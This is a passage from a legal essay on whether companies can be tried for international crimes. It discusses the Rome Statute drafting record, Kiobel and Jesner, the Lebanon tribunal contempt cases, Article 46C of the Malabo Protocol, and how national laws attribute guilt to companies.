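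Stahn, in *Liberals vs. Romantics* (2018), borrows terms from the American theorist George Fletcher to describe the dispute as one between two views of atrocity. The "liberal" view separates each person's wrong from the collective action around it. The "romantic" view treats international crimes as inherently collective and connects them to some degree of collective will. Weigend and the Greek delegate at Rome are on the liberal side. Romantics reply that a trial of individuals leaves out part of what happened. Some executives would not have broken the law in a different company, so a court that convicts only them may assign them more than their share of the guilt.

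Weigend acknowledged the attraction of the romantic view. In a 2008 passage that Stahn quotes, he wrote that "it is not a single individual who sells poison gas to a dictator" but a firm. Yet the British court in the Zyklon B case readily treated the sale as Bruno Tesch's own act. Tesch had both the knowledge and the power to decide. The romantic view is more persuasive when no one person in the firm had both.

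Weigend also worries about human defendants. He asks why a court that can convict a company on a standard as loose as a poor corporate culture should not apply equally loose standards to people. Stahn thinks some existing rules for holding individuals responsible for collective crimes may already be too broad. A treaty could confine the looser standards to companies, but judges who used them every day might still get used to them and begin applying them to people.

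Weigend ended his lecture by asking for tolerance. Countries that use criminal law mainly as a tool of enforcement may punish companies, he said, but should not press the practice on countries where guilt means moral fault. An international court would find this advice hard to follow because it has to apply one law to everybody. Schmidt (2015), in *Crimes of Business in International Law*, concluded that extending the ICC's jurisdiction to companies "would be premature", and that a major obstacle was the unresolved disagreement about whether organizations are real. Röling had also called the idea premature in 1953. Savigny and Gierke's dispute over whether organizations are real is older still. Philosophers will probably never settle it, but many countries have punished companies without waiting for them to agree.

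The objection that a company is incapable of guilt is one of principle, because no treaty text can settle it. Careful drafting could do more to address the other objections, which concern the effects of punishment and the clarity of the law.

### Who bears the punishment

A company cannot feel a fine, so, as Weigend points out, the penalty has to work indirectly, by alarming managers, shareholders or customers, who then change how the company behaves. He asks whether it would be better to directly punish the people responsible. Stahn is more sympathetic to corporate liability, but he also doubts that it deters as well as its supporters hope. He writes that business people weigh the risk of prosecution, but legal persons do not necessarily do the same, and bad publicity may affect them sooner than a slow trial.

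Punishing a company can also be unfair to people who had no part in the crime. A fine reduces the value of everyone's shares, including those of people who bought them after the crime. If a court dissolves the company, employees who knew nothing lose their jobs. Stahn thinks it is hard to argue that shareholders are innocent when the crimes are international, because those who fail to check a company's policies "are not truly innocent". That may be fair to a founder who owns 40 percent of the company, but it is much less fair to someone whose pension fund holds a tiny stake, and it does not address the harm to employees.

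A better reply is that civil damages and German administrative fines fall on the same people, and few lawyers consider them unjust for that reason. Drafters could also limit the penalty to forfeiture of what the company earned from the crime, which would take from shareholders only money they should never have had. Forfeiture would not work against a company that earned little or nothing from its crime, and the argument for it would not justify dissolution, which Stahn treats as a last resort.

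### Executives who escape

The Dutch scholar Harmen van der Wilt, whom Stahn quotes, warns of a trial after which "no one is guilty but the abstract entity". A settlement could lead to this outcome too. Weigend expects that some companies would accept a penalty without a trial to protect their reputations. The directors who negotiate the settlement are spending the shareholders' money, and some of them may be suspects. A prosecutor with a small budget and a difficult case may be glad to accept.

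Van der Wilt would still allow companies to be held liable, but only if individual business leaders were complicit, much as the July text at Rome did. That condition protects against the danger he describes, but if a court required a conviction, it would again be unable to hold the company liable whenever it could not convict the manager. Under the milder rule in the April draft, a company's guilt excuses nobody else, so prosecutors could still try executives but would not have to. The objection is therefore partly about drafting and partly about how prosecutors use their resources.

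*The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law* (2026) presents a related argument that a firm's liability is always incomplete because only people deserve blame. This is a good reason to prosecute executives, but it does not show that courts should leave the company alone. The article accepts that a civil suit against a company such as Meta can help bring about change. Stahn notes that the company may keep the profits if a court tries only the executives.

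### Legality

Under the principle of legality, a court may convict someone only for conduct that was already a crime when it took place. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly, without extending it by analogy, and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

The international lawyer Dov Jacobs relied on this principle in 2014, after appeal judges at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon read the word "person" in its rules as including a company accused of contempt. He wrote that the judges had explained why companies should answer for contempt: "These might be valid reasons, but it's not their job." A contempt judge at the tribunal (2014) also thought that including companies would breach legality, though he accepted that it might be better policy.

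This is a strong objection to judges extending their own jurisdiction, but it doesn't apply to states changing the law for the future. ICC judges could not extend theirs to corporations anyway, because Article 25 limits it to "natural persons". Amending that article would be difficult in practice, since seven-eighths of the Court's members would have to ratify the change.

Legality also requires that people can tell in advance what the law forbids. Weigend's criticism of the organizational model is useful to drafters because it identifies what the model leaves unclear, including what a company must do to avoid having a criminal "culture", who decides this, and whether the prosecutor must prove that better organization would have prevented the crime. Weigend fears that if companies instead have to prove they took every reasonable step, they will be paralysed by worry about how their decisions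 may look in hindsight. A treaty could answer these questions, but only at some length.

### The Rome record in *Kiobel* and *Jesner*

Opponents of corporate guilt also argue that international law has no norm establishing it, because states at the Rome Conference considered trying companies and declined. American judges examined this argument in two civil cases under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal courts for wrongs that violate the law of nations. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has required claimants to rely on a norm that is "specific, universal, and obligatory".

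In the Second Circuit's *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2010), residents of Nigeria accused oil companies of helping the Nigerian government commit serious abuses. Judge José Cabranes, writing for the majority, held that customary international law, the body of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, determines who can be liable as well as what is forbidden. He wrote that the Rome proposal had been "soundly rejected", found no customary rule making companies liable, and dismissed the claims.

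That phrase overstates what happened, since the working group deleted the proposal without a recorded vote after failing to agree. Cabranes argued more carefully in a footnote that a lack of consensus among the Statute's signatories is good evidence of what customary law is *not*. This holds even if the delegates simply ran out of time, because the claimants had to show a universal norm. But it matters that the delegates had failed to agree on the jurisdiction of one criminal court.

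Leval (2010), in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, agreed that the case should fail but rejected the majority's reasoning. He objected that its rule lets people who profit from abuses protect the money from their victims by setting up a company first. A later update to Keitner's *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2010) notes that another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, took the opposite view from the majority in 2011. At the Supreme Court, the British and Dutch governments supported the oil companies. Biggs records that they argued states had "deliberately excluded" corporations from the ICC's jurisdiction. The Court decided the case in 2013 on the separate ground that the relevant conduct had taken place abroad.

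The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *Jesner v. Arab Bank, PLC* (2018). About 6,000 foreign claimants alleged that a Jordanian bank had helped finance attacks by Hamas and other groups, partly by clearing dollar payments through New York. The Court held, five to four, that plaintiffs could not sue foreign corporations under the Alien Tort Statute unless Congress allowed it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy used the Rome record in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, so it is not part of the Court's ruling. He noted that the charters of the Nuremberg, Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and the ICC cover only natural persons, and that the drafters at Rome had considered and rejected a wider rule. He wrote that this "conscious decision" counted against a universal norm of corporate liability. He did not decide whether such a norm exists, and found only enough doubt to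 justify deferring to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, read the same record as a limit on one court's jurisdiction. She argued that international law sets norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, and leaves states to decide how to enforce them. Corporate liability, in her view, is a means of enforcement. States negotiate each tribunal separately, with limited resources and particular aims, and at the Rome conference they left companies out partly because their own laws on corporate liability differed.

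She added that Kennedy's argument from the limits of international tribunals would also rule out civil suits against individuals. No international tribunal has ever had the power to hold human beings civilly liable, yet both sides in *Jesner* accepted that victims could sue individuals under the statute.

Sotomayor's reading fits the Rome drafts better, because they dealt only with the ICC's own powers. But her argument does not establish that corporations are criminally liable. If international law leaves enforcement to states, states may also choose civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal ones, as Germany does. Kennedy's finding that no universal rule requires companies to be liable was well supported.

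The Rome record therefore cannot show that international law forbids states from creating a court for companies. It also reflects what states thought in 1998, and Scheffer told the Supreme Court that practice had since moved towards more corporate criminal liability. Van Sliedregt's *The Future of International Criminal Justice is Corporate* likewise describes growing recognition of corporate liability in international criminal law. But in 2018 Stahn thought it "certainly too early" to call corporate criminal responsibility a general principle of law.

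## The case for trying companies in an international court

Supporters of corporate trials can accept that no general principle yet makes companies criminally liable, because states could give a court power over companies by treaty, as they gave the ICC power over individuals. States would need good reasons to do so and a workable rule for deciding what a company intended or knew.

### What supporters hope to gain

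Van Sliedregt argues that a trial of individuals may leave out much of what happened. Her example is Ituri, a mineral-rich region of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The ICC convicted leaders of armed groups there, including Thomas Lubanga and Germain Katanga, but nobody who had traded with such groups. Yet a UN rapporteur had reported in 2003 that the root causes of the conflict were economic. She expects companies to matter more as the arms trade, environmental destruction and automated weapons become more dangerous. *Establishing Corporate Criminal Liability* goes further and argues that guilt in such cases builds up across a company, so it can be harmful to look only at executives and not at the company's policies and culture.

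A court can describe a company's conduct without trying the company, as the Nuremberg judges did at length in the trial of IG Farben's directors. But the prosecutor needs enough evidence to charge at least one executive. Otherwise there is no trial, and what the company did may never become public.

A more practical reason is compensation for victims. The ICC can order reparations only from someone it has convicted. In Katanga's case it set the sum at $1 million and found that he had no means to pay, so his victims had to rely on a trust fund financed by donations. A mining company would usually have assets. Van Sliedregt writes that states backed the proposal on legal persons in the 1990s because they hoped for compensation. That seems too strong, since its supporters in Rome spoke mainly of fines and confiscation. Victims can also get money without a criminal trial. She cites a civil case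 in which a Florida jury held the banana company Chiquita liable for $38 million over the deaths of eight Colombians, because it had financed the paramilitaries responsible. After *Kiobel* and *Jesner*, though, few foreign victims can rely on American courts.

Supporters also argue that national law has changed since 1998. According to Biggs, most legal systems now have some way of prosecuting legal persons for international crimes, and van Sliedregt considers an international rule only "a small step" from there. Recent treaties suggest that the step is larger. The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention, under which states help each other prosecute the core crimes, requires its members to make companies liable but lets each choose criminal, civil or administrative liability. Van Sliedregt thinks this choice matters less than criminal lawyers suppose. The European Court of Human Rights classifies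 a penalty by its purpose, whatever its label, so a punitive administrative fine brings the same right to a fair trial as a criminal one. German fines can also now reach €10 million or more. These arguments do not answer Weigend's objection, which concerned moral censure rather than the size of the fine.

Fairness between rich and poor countries is the argument for an international court that is hardest to make for national courts. Kyriakakis (2016), in *Corporations before International Criminal Courts*, suggests that corporate trials could have "a redeeming effect" on the reputation of international criminal law, which many critics see as a system for trying Africans. Most multinationals have their headquarters in developed states. National prosecutions are open to a similar criticism. Many rest on universal jurisdiction, a state's power to try certain crimes regardless of where they were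 committed or who committed them. Van Sliedregt cites a count by the campaign group TRIAL International in which 10 of the 13 countries actively prosecuting international crimes were European, while the crimes had mostly taken place in Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

Kyriakakis also notes that a prosecutor may be able to reach only a local subsidiary, which may have little money and which its parent company can dissolve. If most of the companies convicted were such subsidiaries, critics would have little reason to change their minds.

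### The contempt cases at the Lebanon tribunal

One international court, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, has already tried companies. It was set up to try people accused of killing former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri in February 2005. After two Lebanese media companies published details of people they presented as the tribunal's confidential witnesses, it charged each company and one of its journalists with contempt of court. According to the American Society of International Law, Judge Nicola Lettieri, who tried both cases, called the earlier case the first "in the history of international criminal justice" against a legal person.

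| | Al Jadeed | Akhbar Beirut |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Five television episodes, 6 to 10 August 2012 | Two newspaper articles, January 2013, with names and photographs of 32 people |
| Charges | Broadcasting the episodes; leaving them online after a judge ordered their removal | Publishing the articles |
| Company | Acquitted on both charges, September 2015; upheld on appeal, March 2016 | Convicted, July 2016; fined €6,000 |
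| Journalist | Karma Al Khayat, convicted on the second charge and fined €10,000; acquitted on appeal | Ibrahim al-Amin, editor-in-chief, convicted and fined €20,000 |

Lettieri had at first thrown out the charges against both companies because he thought the tribunal could try only human beings. The appeal judges overruled him by a majority in the first case and then applied the same reasoning to the second. They held that most legal systems make corporations liable for serious harm, and that a company that owned a Lebanese television station could foresee criminal liability because Lebanese law already provided for it.

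The tribunal could now try a company, but it still needed a test for when a company commits contempt. Lettieri took his from Lebanese law. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Public Redacted Version of Judgment on Appeal* (2016), the prosecutor had to prove that a specific person was guilty and that this person was a director, manager or representative of the company, or an employee with explicit authority to act in its name. The person must also have committed the crime on the company's behalf or with its means. This is the derivative model without the explicit consent that the Rome drafters required.

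The prosecutor, Kenneth Scott, objected that such a test catches small companies and lets large, complex ones escape. He wanted the judges to accept that the act and the knowledge could be spread across several employees. The defence replied that Lettieri had considered the conduct of two managers, so his test allowed for more complex companies. Although the tribunal had found wide international support for corporate liability, the appeal judges could find no treaty, custom or general principle clear enough to show how a person's acts become a company's, and a majority kept to Lebanese law.

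Al Khayat's appeal depended on an email that a tribunal official sent her on 11 August 2012, with the order to remove the episodes. Lettieri had no proof that she read it, but inferred that she had received it and deliberately ignored it. The appeal judges quashed her conviction. They held that an inference of guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence, and the email might never have arrived or might have gone to her junk folder.

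In the Akhbar Beirut case, Lettieri found that the articles made it objectively likely that the public would lose confidence in the tribunal's ability to protect witnesses, and that their authors intended this. The American Society of International Law's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Issues Contempt Judgment* (2016) summarises his reasoning. Hakimi (2017), in *In re Akhbar Beirut & Al Amin*, identifies the case as the first in which an international court held a company criminally responsible. (Van Sliedregt writes that the tribunal held three television stations in contempt, but it convicted one company, which published a newspaper.)

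Both fines were due by the end of September 2016. The Lebanese news site Naharnet reported in *STL: Contempt Case against al-Amin Closed* (2018) that the tribunal received the editor's payment on 14 August 2018, but that the company's €6,000 was still outstanding when the tribunal announced the payment. The tribunal depended on the Lebanese authorities to collect the company's fine. Delegates in Rome who doubted that the ICC could make an organization pay had a point, since the tribunal had not yet obtained even a small sum from a newspaper with a known address.

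These cases are a narrow precedent for trying companies for atrocities. A court can punish contempt because it needs to protect its proceedings from anyone who disrupts them, but the tribunal had no power to try a company for the bombing that killed Hariri. Its test for corporate guilt came from one country's law. In the only case that ended in a conviction, the newspaper's editor was also guilty, so the judges did not have to decide whether pieces of knowledge held by different employees can be combined and attributed to the company. Even the appeal judges who allowed the trials wrote that international law did not yet oblige states to make companies criminally liable.

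### Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol

Scott had taken his argument about shared knowledge from the Malabo Protocol, a treaty that African Union leaders adopted on 27 June 2014. It would give criminal jurisdiction to a planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights. Two academics, Eric Colvin and Jessie Chella, originally wrote the provisions on companies that became Article 46C for the ICC. Chella (2021), in the ILA Reporter's *A Review of the Malabo Protocol*, recalls that they presented their draft at a conference in Johannesburg in July 2010. The head of the Pan African Lawyers Union, which the African Union had hired to draft the new court's statute, was there, and the lawyers' union reproduced their text.

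The court would try 14 crimes, including the four core crimes that the ICC also tries. The other ten are piracy, terrorism, corruption, money laundering, mercenary activity, unconstitutional changes of government such as coups, the illegal exploitation of natural resources, and three trafficking crimes, covering people, drugs and hazardous waste. Some of these suit companies better than the core crimes do, because a mining company can launder money or extract minerals illegally itself, but is more likely to assist in a massacre than to commit one. Van Sliedregt finds it puzzling that forced labour, a main charge against the German industrialists, is not a separate crime on the list. A prosecutor could still charge it as a war crime or a crime against humanity.

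To see how Article 46C would work, suppose an air freight company flies cargo every week to an airstrip held by a militia that is murdering villagers. A booking clerk knows who the customer is, a loader has seen that the crates hold rifles, and a security adviser has read that the militia kills civilians, but none of them has told the others.

Paragraph 1 gives the court jurisdiction over "legal persons, with the exception of States". This covers the freight company and, on its face, charities, state-owned companies and political parties with legal personality. Poland's question in Rome about the ruling party in a one-party state would come up again. The later paragraphs refer only to a "corporation", so it is unclear how a prosecutor would prove a political party's intention.

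Under paragraph 2, a prosecutor may prove the company's intention by showing that it had a policy of doing "the act which constituted the offence". Board minutes approving the flights would be enough, but Chella expects such evidence to be rare, because few companies order a crime in a way that leaves a record that can be used in court. If the charge is helping the militia, the relevant act is presumably flying the weapons, so a policy of making the flights would prove that the company meant to make them, but not that it knew about the murders. Nor would it prove the intent to destroy a group, which genocide requires.

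Paragraph 3 allows judges to attribute a policy to the company if it is "the most reasonable explanation" of the company's conduct. A year of weekly flights at a negotiated rate, with false entries on the cargo lists, might lead them to conclude that serving the militia was company policy, even though no document mentions it.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 deal with knowledge, which Chella expects to be the main issue in most cases of corporate complicity. The prosecutor must show that someone within the company had "actual or constructive knowledge of the relevant information". Constructive knowledge is what a person ought to have known. The information may be divided among the staff. In the example, judges could add together what the clerk, the loader and the adviser knew and find that the company knew it was arming a militia that murdered civilians. This is called aggregated knowledge, and Australia's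 code does not allow it. Chella traces the theory mainly to American law and notes that other countries have been wary of it.

The last paragraph keeps individuals liable, as the April 1998 draft in Rome did. The company can be convicted without any person being convicted first.

Article 28N, which covers helpers, does not require them to act with the purpose of aiding the crime. Van Sliedregt reads it to mean that knowledge is enough to make a company an accomplice. The freight company could not defend itself by proving that it cared only about its fee, though that argument might succeed under the Rome Statute.

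### Vagueness and fairness

Paragraph 3 is the hardest to reconcile with ordinary criminal procedure. If judges think one explanation of the flights is 40 percent likely and two others are 30 percent likely each, the first is the most reasonable but is still probably wrong. The Lebanon tribunal required an inference to be the only reasonable one. Lettieri's conclusion about Al Khayat's email may well have been the best available explanation, but the appeal judges rejected it because there were other reasonable explanations.

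Chella defends the method by comparing it with the way judges find a legislature's intent. They look for the purpose that makes the best sense of the law, not for what each member of parliament had in mind. She accepts that using this method to interpret an unclear statute is very different from using it to prove a crime. The African court could reduce the problem by treating paragraph 3 as a definition of a corporate policy and still requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt of the conduct from which it infers that policy. Better still, the drafters could replace "most" with "only".

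Paragraphs 4 and 5 are a problem because their effects add up. Constructive knowledge lowers the standard from what employees knew to what they should have known, and aggregation removes the need for any one employee to know all the relevant facts. A court applying both could convict a company of knowing something that nobody in it knew, based on facts that some of its staff had merely overlooked. That is close to negligence, and most of the core crimes require more. The Rome Statute requires intention and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. The Malabo Protocol has no equivalent rule, so judges would have to decide how far constructive knowledge goes.

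Aggregation is fairer when the company is to blame for keeping the facts apart. If the freight company had told its security adviser never to discuss customers with the booking office, few people would object to treating it as knowing what both knew. A large company that failed to connect three facts among millions is much less culpable, but Article 46C treats the two alike. Chella proposes also requiring that the company's culture "caused or encouraged" the crime. This would help to separate the two cases, but it would also raise Weigend's questions about what a criminal culture is.

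Other gaps concern the trial itself. Chella finds no penalties designed for companies and no rule on whether a company and its managers should stand trial together. In 1998, Bergman raised both the conflict of interest at trial and the problem of a company that closes down, but sixteen years later the drafters had not dealt with either. *Modes of Liability and Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2019) similarly criticises Article 28N for lacking the clarity needed to keep trials moving.

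Judges often clarify vague provisions over many cases, but the first defendants are tried before the meaning is settled. Judges would also have little national experience to draw on. Chella reports that Australian prosecutors had never won a case under their code's provisions on corporate culture, which are the closest national equivalent to Article 46C.

### Why the African court does not exist

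The Protocol needs 15 ratifications to enter into force. Angola was the first state to ratify it, depositing its instrument on 31 May 2024 (Schettini, *Is It Time to Reconsider the Creation of an African Criminal Court?*, 2026). Angola was still the only one in June 2026, twelve years after the Protocol was adopted, according to Ayuko's *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name* (2026).

Most of the criticism concerns Article 46A bis, not the provisions on companies. The article bars charges against serving heads of state or government and "other senior state officials based on their functions" while they are in office. Ayuko explains it as a political bargain, meant to persuade sitting leaders to accept an African court after the ICC had charged Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and brought cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. The article contradicts the Rome Statute, under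 which official position gives no protection. In 2019 the ICC's appeal judges also held that customary law had never recognised a head of state's immunity before an international court, though some scholars think the ruling went too far.

The clause would also weaken trials of companies. Suppose the freight company's customer were a president's personal guard. The court could try the company for delivering the rifles, but not the president who ordered the killings, as long as he stayed in office. To convict the company, the judges would have to establish the president's crime without hearing him as a defendant. Supporters want corporate trials to give a fuller account of an atrocity, but the person most responsible would not be on trial.

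Immunity has not persuaded many governments either. Ayuko infers that no exemption is generous enough to make political elites comfortable with a standing criminal court. In September 2025, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving the ICC, which they called an instrument of "neo-colonialist repression", but by June 2026 none of them had ratified the African alternative.

The African court's workload is another worry. It would have 15 judges for 14 crimes, as well as human rights cases and disputes between states, while the ICC has 18 judges for four crimes, according to a Human Rights Watch comparison reported in Legalbrief's *Angola becomes first AU state to ratify Malabo Protocol*. Van Sliedregt adds that African judges have raised concerns about combining criminal and human rights work, and that ratifying states would have to pass a great deal of legislation. Trials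 of multinationals, with their volumes of documents and well-paid lawyers, would take up even more of the judges' time. Human Rights Watch still argues, in *Angola Becomes First Country to Join African Criminal Court* (2024), that a widely ratified court could play a crucial role in fighting impunity. Schettini thinks the African Union needs to adjust the plan to make it workable.

### What it would take to change the Rome Statute

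Colvin and Chella wrote their text for the ICC, so its members could consider it as an amendment to the Rome Statute under Article 121. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them must vote to adopt it. The amendment then enters into force for all members a year after seven-eighths have ratified it. With 120 members, roughly the current number, that means 80 votes and 105 ratifications, so sixteen governments could block the change by not ratifying it. Any member that had not accepted the amendment could leave the Court immediately.

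Amendments to the definitions of crimes follow an easier rule and bind only the states that accept them, but that rule does not cover Article 25. The members tried the harder rule in 2015, when they agreed to delete Article 124, which lets a new member keep its nationals and territory out of the Court's war crimes jurisdiction for seven years. A decade later the deletion was still far short of the ratifications it needed, even though hardly anyone had defended the article. An amendment on companies would meet more opposition.

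States in favour could instead adopt an optional protocol that binds only the states that join it. They could restrict membership to countries that already punish companies, which would largely answer the question about complementarity that Ukraine's delegate asked in 1998. But the ICC's judges would be using a power they lack under Article 25, so the protocol's members would probably need the agreement of the other ICC members, at least on how to pay for the trials. Companies could also move their registration to a country outside the protocol. Moving would help them little if the Court could also act on crimes committed in a member state, but then the states where atrocities happen would have to join.

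Van Sliedregt made the most specific recent proposal for the ICC in March 2025. She would borrow a formula from European Union law on fraud and add it to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers superior responsibility. A company would be liable if someone in a leading position committed a crime for its benefit, or if that person's lack of supervision allowed a subordinate to do so. Unlike the July 1998 text, her proposal would not require prosecutors to convict the individual first. She considers it less controversial than Article 46C because it stays within the derivative model. She also suggests that the ICC, under pressure from powerful states, might do better to pursue companies that fuel conflicts than senior officials. But powerful states also protect their companies, as the British and Dutch governments did in *Kiobel*.

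Her clause would still need the seven-eighths majority, and Article 25(1) would also have to change. The clause would cover cases where a director of the freight company arranged the flights knowing what the militia was doing, or where a dispatcher did so while the director paid no attention. It would not cover the flights in the original example, where the clerk, the loader and the adviser each knew one fact and nobody knew enough to be guilty. Article 46C would cover those flights, but governments are less likely to accept it.

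## The case for leaving companies to national courts

Many national prosecutors can already charge a company under their own criminal code, without waiting for governments to agree on either text. Mendez of the Philippines argued in 1953 that corporations belonged under domestic courts. This approach avoids the dispute about guilt, because a French court can convict a company and a German authority can fine one for similar conduct without either country accepting the other's theory of what a company is. National courts can also collect fines more easily. The Lebanon tribunal was still waiting for its €6,000 almost two years after the fine was due, whereas a court in the country where a company banks can seize the money.

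Scheffer's version of the argument is practical. He supported the claimants in *Kiobel*, so he does not object in principle to holding companies liable. In a 2016 article quoted by van Sliedregt, he writes that complementarity will become "more plausible" for companies if states amend the Rome Statute and a significant number of them also rewrite their criminal codes. She reads him as favouring ICC jurisdiction over companies. But if that jurisdiction can work only once many member states can prosecute companies themselves, national reform has to come first or at least at the same time. So for now, his reasoning supports the same national reforms as the view that companies should never face an international court.

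### Two treaty provisions

States have negotiated one treaty that requires such reform and are preparing to negotiate another. In 2019 the International Law Commission completed draft articles for a convention on crimes against humanity. The convention would have no court of its own. It would oblige states to make these acts crimes under national law, and to prosecute suspects or hand them over. Article 6(8) would require each state to take measures to make legal persons, including companies, liable under criminal, civil or administrative law.

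Two qualifications weaken this duty. It is subject to each state's "national law" and applies only "where appropriate". According to the Commission's commentary, quoted in TRIAL International's *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026), even a state that normally punishes companies may decide that doing so is inappropriate for crimes against humanity. TRIAL International concludes that a state could do nothing and still comply. That is hard to dispute, because the state itself decides what is appropriate.

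The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention is stricter than Article 6(8) of the draft articles on crimes against humanity. Its Article 15 requires states to take whatever measures are necessary to make companies liable for taking part in genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. States adopted the convention in May 2023 and began signing it in February 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. TRIAL International points out that the drafters took Article 15's wording from the UN conventions against organized crime and corruption. The organization asks why states should accept a weaker duty for crimes against humanity than for bribery, and has proposed a replacement for Article 6(8).

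| | Draft Article 6(8) | Ljubljana–The Hague, Article 15 | TRIAL International's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to make companies liable | Only "where appropriate" and subject to national law | Yes, in line with the state's legal principles | Yes, without qualification |
| Form of liability | Criminal, civil or administrative | Criminal, civil or administrative | Criminal, civil or administrative |
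| Penalties | Not specified | Effective, proportionate and dissuasive, including monetary ones | The same, plus other measures such as bans on public contracts |
| Must a person be liable first? | Not specified | Not specified | No |

Neither treaty text defines whose acts count as the company's. A state could therefore comply with Article 15 by passing a law as narrow as the Rome working paper of July 1998, under which a company could be held liable only after a manager had been convicted. The rule in the last row of the proposal would prevent this. TRIAL International took it from a draft UN treaty on business and human rights.

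Van Sliedregt's earlier article, *Criminalization under National Law*, welcomes the clause on legal persons and considers general wording suitable for a treaty that leaves each state to fit the crimes into its existing legal concepts. That freedom lets Germany join without giving up its view of guilt, but it also lets a less willing government change very little. Removing "where appropriate" would deal with most of this problem with little effect on Germany, which could still choose administrative fines.

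### The UN negotiations in late 2026

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a treaty conference on the draft articles. The International Commission of Jurists says the conference will take place in 2028 and 2029. A preparatory committee met in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026, and governments had until 30 April to propose amendments. Raman (2026) counts 64 documents from 62 states and other entities in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*. The UN secretariat has finished combining the proposals with the draft (United Nations, *Proposals for amendments*). The committee will take up the combined text from 12 to 15 April 2027 (United Nations, *Preparatory Committee*).

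Legal persons have not been a prominent subject in discussions of the draft articles on crimes against humanity. Raman reports that governments mostly wanted to add acts to the definition of these crimes, such as forced marriage and the slave trade, and she does not mention companies. Germany supports Article 6 as it stands, including the paragraph on legal persons. Canada proposed no change to the article, although it had earlier suggested moving that paragraph into an article of its own. France had made a similar suggestion and pointed to the Ljubljana–The Hague Convention as a source of clearer wording. But the comments on Article 6 in France's *Observations of the Government of the French Republic regarding the draft articles* are about penalties, chiefly the death penalty.

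TRIAL International lists Mexico, France, Thailand, Czechia and Sierra Leone as supporters of a provision that would require states to pass national laws on the liability of legal persons. Mexico and Thailand both opposed a provision on legal persons in Rome, but they may not have changed their minds, since this one would leave the ICC as it is. Their support is good evidence that governments find liability in national courts easier to accept.

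Not everyone accepts the paragraph. A United Nations record of an earlier debate shows that one delegation asked to delete it, arguing that neither customary law nor enough state practice supported it. This is a weak reason for deletion, because states often use treaties to create duties that custom does not impose. Raman expects the procedure to favour the existing draft, since a government that wants a change has to argue for it provision by provision. If she is right, the paragraph and both its qualifications will probably survive.

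### How national laws blame a company

Because the treaties leave the choice to states, a company's guilt depends on which country's law applies. Two versions of the air freight example show how these laws differ. In one, a dispatcher knowingly arranges the flights while the director pays no attention. In the other, the clerk, the loader and the security adviser each know only one fact.

| Law | Whose conduct or fault counts | The dispatcher knows | Three employees each know one fact |
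|---|---|---|---|
| France, Criminal Code, Article 121-2 | Organs and representatives | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| United States, federal case law | Any employee acting within the job and for the company's benefit | Liable | Possibly liable |
| Australia, Criminal Code, section 12.3 | The board, senior managers or the corporate culture | Liable if the culture tolerated or led to the crime | Doubtful |
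| EU, Directive 2017/1371, Article 6 | People in leading positions, or their failure to supervise | Liable if lack of supervision made the crime possible | Not liable |
| Germany, Regulatory Offences Act, sections 30 and 130 | Managers, or their failure to supervise | Administrative fine | No fine |

In France, the dispatcher is not an organ of the company and usually not a representative. But French courts also treat someone as a representative if management has formally delegated powers to them, so the outcome could depend on an internal document. A large company with long chains of command is better protected than a family firm whose owner books the flights. The prosecutor at the Lebanon tribunal made the same complaint about the derivative model.

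American law is much harsher. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had given to a sugar refiner. Federal courts have since held that a company can be guilty whatever the employee's rank, and even if it had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court also allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. That case was about a failure to report large cash withdrawals, and a court might hesitate to do the same for a war crime. The federal statutes on genocide and war crimes (18 U.S.C. §§ 1091 and 2441) apply to "whoever" commits them, which federal law defines to include corporations.

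Australia's code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" within the company. A prosecutor could argue that managers who never asked what their customers did had created a culture that tolerated the dispatcher's crime. Under the code, culture is only a means of proving the company's state of mind, so Van Sliedregt goes too far in citing the code as an example of a law that requires no guilty mind.

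The EU directive covers fraud against the EU's budget, not atrocities. Under it, a person holds a leading position if they can represent the company, take decisions for it or exercise control within it. This formula dates from a 1997 protocol, and the EU used it again in a 2024 directive on breaches of sanctions. Van Sliedregt would add the same formula to the Rome Statute, with the same results for the freight company.

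German law produces nearly the same results by different means. Section 30 allows courts to fine a company when a manager commits an offence, and section 130 makes failure to supervise an offence in itself. German law therefore differs from its neighbours' more in the label and the moral censure than in which companies have to pay. When knowledge is divided among employees, Germany, France and the EU all reach the same result, and only American law comes close to Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol.

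### Jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad

A prosecutor also needs jurisdiction over what happened at the foreign airstrip. States can usually try their own nationals for serious crimes committed abroad, and a company generally has the nationality of the state where it is registered, so universal jurisdiction is often unnecessary. Draft Article 7 of the convention on crimes against humanity would require states to have jurisdiction over their nationals' crimes abroad and over any suspect in their territory whom they do not extradite.

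Universal jurisdiction matters when the company is foreign, but its usual conditions were clearly written for human beings. French courts can use it only at the prosecutor's request and only against someone who usually resides in France. According to France's observations, judges consider how long and why the person has been there, and their family, social, material and professional ties. A foreign mining company with a sales office in Paris has professional ties but cannot have family ones, and the test does not settle whether it resides there. It is also unclear when a company is present in a country. Police can arrest a visiting general at the airport, but a company might be "present" through a branch, a subsidiary or only a bank account. The treaty also relies on states choosing between extraditing and prosecuting a suspect, which does not work for companies because they cannot be extradited.

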